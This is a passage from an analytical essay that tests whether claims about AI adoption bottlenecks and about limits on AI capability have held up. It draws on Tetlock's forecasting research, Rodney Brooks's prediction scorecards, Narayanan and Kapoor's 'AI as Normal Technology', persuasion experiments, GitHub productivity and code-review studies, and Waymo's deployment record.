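| The condition never came about | "That was not the kind of change I meant" | "The AI was not smart enough yet" |
| Bad luck | "An emergency swept the usual rules away" | "A lawsuit held everything up" |
| It nearly happened | "The trial almost failed" | "The AI almost found the cure" |
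| Wrong only about timing | "The delays will come at the next stage" | "The change is a few years late" |
| The right mistake | "Somebody had to resist the hype" | "Somebody had to sound the alarm" |

Any of these excuses may be true in a given case. Lawsuits do cause delays, and some forecasters are unlucky. A simple check for bias is whether the forecaster would accept the same excuse from an opponent. Collins reports that Tetlock's experts often excused themselves because an event had nearly happened, but almost never asked for the same leniency for others.

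The excuses seem to help experts stay confident. In one of Tetlock's earlier studies, experts rated on a nine-point scale how well they had understood the basic forces behind a situation. Those whose forecasts had come true gave themselves average scores of 6.5 to 7.6, depending on the subject, while those whose forecasts had failed averaged 6.3 to 7.1. In a 2002 chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock found that experts who strongly preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions were especially likely to hold on to their beliefs.

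Tetlock calls experts who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who combine many smaller ideas "foxes". According to Collins, when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19 per cent. In the earlier example, an unexpectedly fast change should reduce confidence in a long delay from 50 per cent to 5. A typical fox would drop to about 23 per cent, and a typical hedgehog only to about 41. If hedgehogs on both sides of the AI argument behave the same way, even a clear result will not end the debate quickly.

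### "A smarter AI would get round it"

People who expect rapid change often answer a bottleneck claim by saying that a more intelligent machine would find a way round the obstacle. *Think Twice*, for example, suggested that a higher intelligence might need far fewer experiments. This answer may well be right, but no failure could refute it, because whenever an AI can't get round an obstacle, a later one still might.

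In the strict versions of the two claims, the sceptic holds that the change will take at least time T, however intelligent the AI. The opponent denies this and holds that some AI, if intelligent enough, would bring about the change sooner. A single change that took less than T would refute the sceptic and prove the opponent right, while a slower one would settle nothing, because a more intelligent AI might have been faster. On this narrow point the sceptic's claim is more scientific, because it can be refuted. The opponent's can't, since Popper observed that no one can refute a statement that something exists if it doesn't say where or when to look.

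The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. Both positions are about what happens after advanced AI exists, so earlier developments do not test either one.

Tetlock had seen something similar in the 1980s, when American liberals were sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse surprised both sides, but advisers on each found ways to explain why they had been wrong. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", a situation in which people get no useful feedback and so never correct themselves.

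Each side can make its claim easier to disprove by saying how large an effect it expects. Someone who expects fast change could say, for instance, that an AI able to do a biologist's desk work for a year without help will at least halve the time it takes to develop a new drug. A sceptic could predict that the same AI would cut that time by less than a quarter. If such an AI appeared, the result could prove either of them wrong, or both if the time fell by between a quarter and a half.

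### Hard to test and still true

A bottleneck sceptic can reply that a claim may be hard to test and still be true. That is correct, and some untested conditional claims deserve a lot of confidence. In 1960 no spacecraft had reached Mars, but any competent engineer could have said that the trip would take months if somebody tried it with the rockets of the time. That prediction would have relied on laws of motion that astronomers had tested for centuries. Mariner 4, the first spacecraft to fly past Mars successfully, took about seven and a half months.

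The engineer could be confident because every step of the reasoning had passed tests elsewhere. Only some of the steps in Kelly's reasoning have been tested. Biologists have measured how fast cells divide and how long mice live, so we can safely say that an experiment that follows mice through their whole lives will take years. Nobody has measured how many such experiments a superhuman researcher would need, or whether it could find a treatment without them. The tested steps support the claim that there will be some delay, but they don't show that it will last decades rather than a few years.

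The economist John Cochrane defended Tetlock's hedgehogs by suggesting that experts with a deep grasp of cause and effect might be good at conditional forecasts, which Tetlock had not asked for in his study. If so, someone who knows exactly why drug trials take years might be worth listening to about AI even if their other predictions were poor. Gardner and Tetlock thought the idea deserved a test but doubted it. They knew of practically no evidence that experts judge the consequences of a change better than they judge whether it will happen, and they noted that experts do worse as the combinations of events become more complicated.

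The strong claim that delays will keep people safe requires that the delays affect the dangerous steps, that they last long enough, and that people use the time. A sceptic who was 80 per cent sure of each condition, given the ones before it, should be only about 51 per cent sure of all three (0.8³).

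## Authors who made both kinds of forecast

A few sceptics have forecast both what machines will be able to do and how quickly people will adopt them. Comparing these two kinds of forecast is fairer than comparing Dreyfus with Kelly, because the same person made both, with the same knowledge and outlook. If bottleneck claims are more reliable than claims about AI's limits, these sceptics' forecasts of slow adoption should have been more accurate than their forecasts of what machines could not do.

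The roboticist Rodney Brooks has the longest record. In 2014 he saw no need to worry about malevolent AI for a few hundred years. On 1 January 2018 he published forecasts with dates for self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. He tried to keep to subjects he knew. He nearly included a forecast of when Bitcoin, then worth more than $12,000, would fall to $200, but left it out because he had no experience of pricing Bitcoin.

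In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his forecasts had held up "pretty well" after eight years, though he had been a little too optimistic overall. In July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he scored seven more of them early because he thought he could already see how they would turn out.

### Forecasts that succeed by default

Brooks attached one of three labels to nearly all his forecasts. "No earlier than 2028", which he shortened to NET 2028, means the event will not happen before 2028. "By 2028" means it will have happened by that year. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050.

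A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast fails only if the event happens early, so it stays right if the event never happens. A "by" forecast would fail in that case. Brooks predicted that in his lifetime no two cities would have a regular hyperloop service, which would carry passengers through a near-vacuum tube. He counted himself right 26 years early, when the last company working on one closed.

The credit a successful NET forecast deserves depends on what other people expected. Suppose an enthusiast gives a robot a 20 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, and a sceptic gives it 5 per cent. The probability that ten years pass without it is about 11 per cent on the enthusiast's view (0.8¹⁰) and 60 per cent on the sceptic's (0.95¹⁰), so ten years without the robot favour the sceptic by more than five to one. If everyone had put the chance at 5 per cent, the same ten years would not favour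 any one person's forecast over another's.

Executives disagreed with Brooks about self-driving cars, and he keeps a chart of twenty predictions they were making in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none of those had come true. His own dates for cars deserve more than the usual credit, since people who were spending large sums on the technology had expected faster progress.

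### Sorting the forecasts

Brooks's lists on cars and on AI contain 39 dates, counting entries with two dates twice. Seven are about what journalists, investors and researchers would say or think. The table sorts the other 32 into forecasts about capability and forecasts about deployment. A forecast counts as capability if it was only about what a machine could do, including in a laboratory demonstration, and as deployment if it was about products on sale, services in cities, a share of sales or a change in the rules.

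| Kind of forecast | Dates | Date reached or scored early, with no early arrival noted | Missed | Disputed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Deployment | 25 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The deployment forecasts have not done better than the capability forecasts. All four capability forecasts whose dates have passed appear to have been right. For example, Brooks said that nobody would demonstrate before 2025 a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to just inside a front door, and nobody did. Both rows look good mainly because nearly every forecast in them said only that something would happen "no earlier than" (NET) a given date.

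Some of the deployment forecasts also succeeded for a reason unrelated to bottlenecks. Brooks forecast that no parcel-carrying robots would be in regular use before 2028. He scored this as correct in July 2026, 18 months early, because he had seen no plausible demonstration of one. Since there is no such robot to deploy, the forecast provides no evidence about how quickly people would adopt one that worked.

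Electric cars are a clearer example, although they are not AI. They already worked well in 2018, when Brooks forecast that they would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027. Their US share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent, but it reached 10.5 per cent in the third quarter as buyers hurried to claim a tax credit that was about to end. In Norway their share was 89 per cent in 2024, which Brooks attributes largely to taxes on petrol cars. A technology that already works can therefore spread slowly, but how slowly depends a great deal on government policy.

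### Where the pessimist was too hopeful

The "by" dates that Brooks missed are stronger evidence that the world moves slowly, because those forecasts could come true only if the events happened in time. Even Brooks, whom enthusiasts thought far too pessimistic, expected faster progress than there was.

He got three forecasts wrong. He expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, but Boeing, the second, did not do so until June 2024. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. One of the two companies offering them last flew in June 2024 and is building new vehicles, and the other paused its flights in January 2026 for two years to concentrate on the Moon. The third wrong forecast was about a conversational agent, which he expected to be in use in 2025.

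A fourth forecast may also prove wrong. Brooks predicted that by 2031 some large city would ban parking and human drivers from a substantial area so that driverless cars could operate freely there. He now says that no city has considered this, except perhaps Singapore.

These misses suggest that even a pessimist underestimates delay, although two of the three concern rockets. Slow adoption did not cause the only miss about AI, which concerned a conversational agent. Brooks wanted an agent that could remember long-term context and avoid obvious repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, and allowed only about two more years for products because Google and Amazon already had talking devices in people's homes.

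In January 2024 Brooks thought half of this had arrived. ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation without falling into patterns, but it had no lasting memory beyond the text of the conversation. Two years later he concluded he had been too optimistic, and that such agents still lacked an ability, something like a memory of past events. Companies have since let chatbots carry notes from one conversation to the next, so a lenient judge might say he was right about 2025. His NET date of 2023 is right either way.

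### Driverless taxis and other disputed cases

Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis is the hardest to defend. In 2018 he said that before 2032 no large American city would have a service that let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area. In January 2025 he admitted that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years earlier than he predicted, but he does not think it counts.

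One reason is that people help the cars. Waymo's staff can send instructions to a car that is stuck, and the company pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes sent requests for a human to confirm what to do. When too many requests came in at once, waiting cars blocked the junctions. Brooks also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his house.

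The helpers matter because their wages reduce what a company saves by not employing drivers. In July, however, Brooks agreed to count services with remote helpers towards a different forecast, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. This put that forecast at little risk, since Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026. If he applied the same definition to his 2032 forecast, only the complaint about drop-off points could save it, and that seems too minor. The forecast has failed because he was too pessimistic.

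Brooks's two taxi forecasts together are the best evidence in his record for a bottleneck on putting AI to use. The service arrived years before he expected, but it is spreading between cities no faster than he expected. Some of the delay, however, comes from faults in the cars themselves. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

Brooks has a better defence on flying cars. He forecast that no American with enough money would be able to buy one before 2036. In March 2026 the head of a company told him about six sales of a single-seat electric aircraft at $4 million each. The aircraft has no wheels and cannot move along the ground. Brooks had meant a vehicle that both drives and flies, which is what "flying car" used to mean.

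Brooks is less strict about another forecast, that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Brooks counts the large language models of 2023 as a success, and he deserves credit for saying that people would already have published papers on whatever the next big thing turned out to be. But as he explains in his review, these models are neural networks with even more layers. By the standard he applies to "driverless" cars, which excludes those with remote helpers, the models ought not to count as "beyond deep learning".

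### Robot hands, and four speeds of change

Brooks's forecasts about robot hands have not yet been proved wrong. They are really claims about ability, and the table counts them under deployment only because he wrote that dexterous hands would be "generally available" no earlier than 2030. He also predicted that they would be generally available by 2040, adding "I hope!" In 2025 he forecast that the dexterity of robots in ordinary use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036.

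Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories. In January 2026 he reported that suction grippers had become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, while jointed hands had improved very slowly. He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots as if they were characters in a video game, which leaves out the forces and inertia that real hands have to manage. This is a limit on one way of building hands, like the limit Minsky and Papert found for one kind of network. A company that trained its robots differently could avoid it, and Brooks is confident of his diagnosis only for the next ten years.

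Brooks's forecasts about AI's limits have held up best for tasks that require a machine to touch things. They have held up there even though many companies have been spending heavily on humanoid robots, which shows that forecasts about AI's limits do not always fail.

In August 2026 Brooks set out the general view behind his dates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. A new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Hype can spread within months. Software typically takes twenty years or more to reach mass use, and hardware takes longer still. Reshaping the world economy, as electric power and shipping containers did, takes more than fifty years of large-scale use. Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they see one of these happen quickly and expect the others to happen quickly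 too.

One of his examples is the self-driving car. In 1987 he heard a talk about a car that had driven itself on a motorway near Munich. Almost forty years later, Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the cars there. Another example is Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991 but that Microsoft did not adopt until 2012.

Brooks treats two bottlenecks as regularities in history: research ideas form slowly, which delays building AI, and products spread slowly, which delays acting with it. He does not say what would break either pattern. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years where they had once been 20 to 50, he replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. People have said the same about many technologies that disappointed them, but Brooks could give that answer to any claim of acceleration,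 including a true one, and he offered no measurement that would distinguish true claims from false ones. His longest period is also very hard to test, because if large language models came into mass use in 2023, their fifty years will end in 2073.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI could not do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, and the essay is now probably the best-known statement of the bottleneck view. They divide the path from invention to impact into stages, and they think that each stage has its own speed limit and that the whole process takes decades. Slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. The method is language models, the product is an editor that writes code, early adoption is individuals using it to make simple apps, and adaptation would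 be software tailored to each person.

They had some evidence for this, having collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used the kind of network behind today's language models. They attributed this mainly to safety concerns, because it is harder to foresee how a complicated model will go wrong.

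In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They were most confident of this when the comparison was with teams of people using simple automated tools. They accept that machines can far outperform people at chess, but they think few real-life tasks are like that. In many other tasks, they think, chance plays so large a part that some error is "irreducible", meaning that nobody can remove it, and people already perform close to that limit.

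These are claims that AI's capabilities have a ceiling, made by two authors known for arguing about bottlenecks. The claims are a useful test because the same two people said, in the same month, that AI would spread slowly and that it would not do certain things much better than people.

### Testing the prediction about persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants whose views could be changed. In the main design, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that tried to change their mind, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a non-political topic.

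The 56 human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

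| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 or 14 points. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9, for a coached debater. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

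The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the best people were just as persuasive as the AI at the same speed. But it also makes persuasion look more like chess than they expected, since Deep Blue also won through quantity.

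The experiment does not match the wording of the prediction, because a person who changes their mind about a policy is not acting against their own interest. The last of the four experiments comes a little closer, since people could give away real money. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. Still, most donors would not say they had harmed themselves.

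Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, came closer to testing self-interest. They paid people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-option questions. A partner, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. The human partners earned more when they succeeded, and anyone who accepted a wrong answer lost money.

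When the partner pushed the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46 per cent of the time with Claude and 35 per cent with a human. Some of them would have got the question wrong on their own, so these figures exaggerate how often persuasion worked, but the gap of about 10 points is a fair comparison because Liu and colleagues assigned partners at random. When the partner pushed the right answer, quiz takers chose it 89 per cent of the time with Claude and 85 per cent with a human. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while the human partners' did not.

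This is still not quite the test Narayanan and Kapoor described. In the quiz, the human persuaders had a reason to try hard but no special training, and the people they persuaded did not know they were acting against their own interest. Hackenburg and colleagues used trained persuaders, but did not have them ask for anything harmful. Both experiments also used individuals rather than teams, and a team might be able to write as fast as an AI. Repeating the quiz with a team of champion debaters as the persuaders could settle much of this.

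The prediction has not strictly failed yet, but the reasoning behind it now looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that people were already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve, but in text conversations the AI did much better than the best people Hackenburg and colleagues could find.

### Testing the prediction about forecasting

The prediction about geopolitical forecasting has held up better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, a test in which people and AI systems estimate the probability of future events. Their score is the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. "Superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored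 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101.

If AI had kept improving at the same rate, it would have caught up around the end of 2026. Catching up would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who said only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. Many of the test's questions are also not about geopolitics. Their prediction can't be seriously checked until AI systems have had time to pull ahead, if they can.

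The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote AI 2027, argues that there is no reason for the limit of forecasting skill to lie at the current human level, because people have repeatedly surpassed what looked like the limit. In 1980 an observer would have taken professional pundits for the limit, later Tetlock's superforecasters working alone, and later still teams of them. The project grants that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, because forecasting may be nearer to its theoretical limit than most tasks.

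The critics also say that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. In their 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never thought of human ability as a matter of biology. They say people get better as their data and tools improve, and some of those tools will be AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think huge amounts of computation help in forecasting as they do in chess, so a trained team with simple software should be able to reach nearly all the accuracy possible.

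That answer is reasonable, but it could make the prediction impossible to refute. If the human team may use the best AI available, it can always copy the AI's answer, so AI can never win. The original wording avoids this by allowing only "simple" tools, and anyone who scores the prediction later should apply that limit.

### How much the main claim rules out

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rest their case on either prediction. In the 2025 guide, they say their core claim is about how AI affects society. They argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that people can influence the result at many steps in between. They call this "a very weak claim" and say many readers find it almost tautological. They add that it does not depend on any particular effect AI may or may not have.

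On this description, a failed prediction about persuasion does not damage the core claim, but that claim does not support much either. Many steps need not take decades, since people could go through all of them in a few years. The forecast of decades comes from history and from the authors' judgement about institutions, so a reader can accept the core claim and reject the forecast.

*AI as Normal Technology* is also partly a prescription, as its authors say. They want people to use the steps between invention and impact to keep control of AI. When critics ask them to describe 2035 or 2045, they decline because they think the answer depends on what people decide. But they did predict that the world in 2027 would look much as it did in 2025.

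After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many disappointed users took an interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The two replied that these users might have misunderstood it, because it predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. They therefore cannot later count a run of disappointing models in their favour.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who is on the other side of the argument and later helped write AI 2027, published a description of what 2026 might look like. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. He conceded the second point in a conversation with one of them. This suggests that effects on society are harder to foresee than capabilities, but they don't always come late. Some, such as the harm chatbots have done to some users'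 mental health, came sooner than almost anyone expected.

### The reply about speed

The AI Futures Project objects that the 50 prediction tools are evidence only about the most cautious users. A hospital may take years to buy an official system while its doctors privately ask a chatbot for advice. The project thinks that the boldest users will set the pace, and that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most to the danger it fears. AI companies can use their own latest models at once and face little regulation, so slow adoption elsewhere need not slow AI research.

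This is a strong reply to anyone who concludes that AI is safe because hospitals and courts are slow to adopt it. It is weaker as a prediction about the economy, because doctors can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without their hospital changing how it is organised.

The two sides also disagree about driverless cars. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a program called AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while teaching cars to drive took more than two decades. Cars have to collect experience on real roads, and safety limits how fast a company can expand each round of testing. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It argues that cars took so long because their software learned inefficiently, and that future AI may learn faster.

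Both are partly right, because learning to drive and proving that the driving is safe are separate tasks. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles that people drive. To be 95 per cent sure that its self-driving cars had a lower death rate, a company would need them to drive about 240 million miles without a death. Better learning could remove most of the delay in learning to drive, but it would not remove the delay in proving safety unless regulators accepted other evidence, such as simulations or the number of minor crashes.

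Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The point is fair, since both sides expect a gradual beginning.

### What the authors agreed would change their minds

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk with three people who wrote AI 2027. All five expected AI to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, which they defined as systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do. None of them thought strong AGI was likely before 2029. They also thought AI might match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, so Narayanan and Kapoor's view does not depend on AI progress stalling.

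Even this agreed forecast may have been too cautious about capabilities. The five authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but a mathematician guided the search, so the forecast has not clearly failed. It still has more than two years to run. Narayanan and Kapoor also made a bolder forecast, that people will be better than the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This claim is about ability, and events could refute it decades before 2075.

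They have said that strong AGI within a decade would count against them, and so would AI that improves itself. They do not expect such AI to lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain. But in a footnote to the 2025 guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement. Their opponents expect it to, so both sides have agreed in advance to take progress in automating AI research seriously as evidence.

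Narayanan also seems to have given a test that could be checked sooner. According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online discussion, he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over. In August 2026 the forecaster with the list of ten tasks still thought it unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, which suggests that no such assistant had arrived. If so, Narayanan's view passed a test that it could have failed. But the test was about what AI could do, so it provides little evidence of how quickly people would have adopted a working assistant.

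In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's effects on jobs would be slow, but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that they had never used slow adoption to argue that such misuse was unlikely. They noted that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how much governments invest in defence. They could therefore be right about the economy for decades without this being a reason to worry less about misuse.

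## What has been measured about delay

Slow adoption supports a bottleneck claim only if the people and rules around a tool caused the delay, rather than defects in the tool. The two causes are hard to tell apart from outside because a hospital behaves much the same whether it is rejecting a bad tool or resisting a good one.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence has this problem. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their example of a program from the health software company Epic that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, so a hospital that was slow to rely on it was protecting its patients from a defective product.

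To separate the two causes of delay, researchers need to keep one fixed. If the same AI spreads in one city but not in another, something about the cities must explain the difference. If nothing changes except the AI, and people start using it once it improves, its defects caused the delay. Hardly anyone has designed a study this way, but several measurements come close.

### Software

Programmers don't need a licence or anyone's approval to use AI, and their tools record almost everything they do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used these records in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* to study more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared programmers who started using AI with similar programmers who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier.

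The gains from AI shrank at almost every stage of software development. A developer writes lines of code and saves them in batches called commits. A pull request asks colleagues to check a set of changes and add it to the project, and a release is a finished version for people to use.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Increase with all AI tools | Increase without agents that work unsupervised |
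|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | About 1,630% | About 970% |
| Commits | 180% | 145% |
| Pull requests | 150% | 75% |
| Projects worked on | 50% | 40% |
| Releases | Not measured | 30% |

People usually quote the fall from 180 per cent to 30, which slightly exaggerates the loss. The 180 includes the work of unsupervised agents, but the 30 excludes it because those agents cannot issue releases themselves. Comparing 145 per cent with 30 is fairer and still shows a large loss.

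Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work. How much extra code can make up for a shortage of human work depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. If code and human work start at 1 and matter equally, the output of one stage is

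(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent, about as much as an unlimited amount of code would. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows how a human stage can cap the gains from AI, which is the point of a middle bottleneck claim.

The fall could also mean that much of the extra code is not worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found more new products overall in four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, but no increase in how much people used new products in their first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor or people take time to discover good ones, and the data are consistent with both. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen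 customers new apps made with and without AI and recording which ones they keep.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI tools. They reached the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer wrote 44 pull requests, up from 21 in early 2025. AI may not have caused all of this increase. The paper's main estimate, which compares developers only with others in the same month, is that AI raised output by 46 per cent.

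Output hardly changed when the order came. It rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more. If the later gains came from practice, people's need to learn was a real bottleneck. But three new AI models came out during the study. He and his colleagues tried to measure the models' effect, but a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to matter as much as the real ones, so they could not separate the effect of better AI from that of more practice.

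Demirer and colleagues have some evidence that the models mattered more than practice. Among the first users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the gains levelled off under two versions of the model and rose sharply when a third, Opus 4.5, arrived. People who adopted a simpler tool in 2022, whose model did not change for months, showed no such rise. The simpler tool also took less learning, so the comparison is not decisive. A company could settle the question by giving the new model to half its developers, chosen at random, while the other half kept practising with the old one.

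The clearest bottleneck at the company was code review, in which colleagues check a change before it is added to the codebase. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the company responded mostly by having AI review the changes. The share of changes that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share of changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but many defects never lead to a reversal.

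Other organisations show signs of the same thing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did show one. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among the contributors who automated most, human review fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

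These results count against the hope that delay will keep people safe. In software, the slow step was also the safety check, and the company did less checking when it held up work.

### Driverless cars

Waymo's taxis have faced both kinds of delay. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute independent of Waymo, compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68 per cent fewer crashes of the sort people would report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the data covered few miles, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

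Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles up to June 2026 and show 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. They imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Because serious injuries are much more common than deaths, counting them lets a company prove its cars safe in far fewer miles than the 240 million without a death that it might otherwise need. Proving safety still takes time, but how long depends partly on what evidence regulators accept.

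This record covers city streets because the human figures Waymo uses for comparison leave out freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed section of freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country.

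California's ban on Waymo's cars from freeways does not support a bottleneck claim, because the delay comes from a defect in the AI rather than from state caution about a capable machine. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had already entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times by June, and that earlier corrections had not solved the problem. The state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

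*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes Waymo's absence from the city to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Waymo was operating in ten other US cities at the time. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the state's governor dropped a plan to legalise driverless taxi services after union leaders objected. One of the unions represents more than 70,000 gig workers.

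These cases are close to an ideal comparison, because the same cars carry passengers in one city and are illegal or unwelcome in another. The cars' technical limits may still explain part of the difference, since New York and Boston have snowy winters and Waymo has operated mostly in warmer places. Its progress in snowy cities that allow it would show how much the weather matters.

Waymo has grown quickly where it is welcome, and the Miami Herald reports that it now provides 500,000 trips a week. Driverless taxis therefore support the weak claim, and they show that well-organised opponents can delay deployment indefinitely. They provide little evidence about how dangerous AI is, because an AI that wanted to do harm would not seek permission first.

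### Radiology and new drugs

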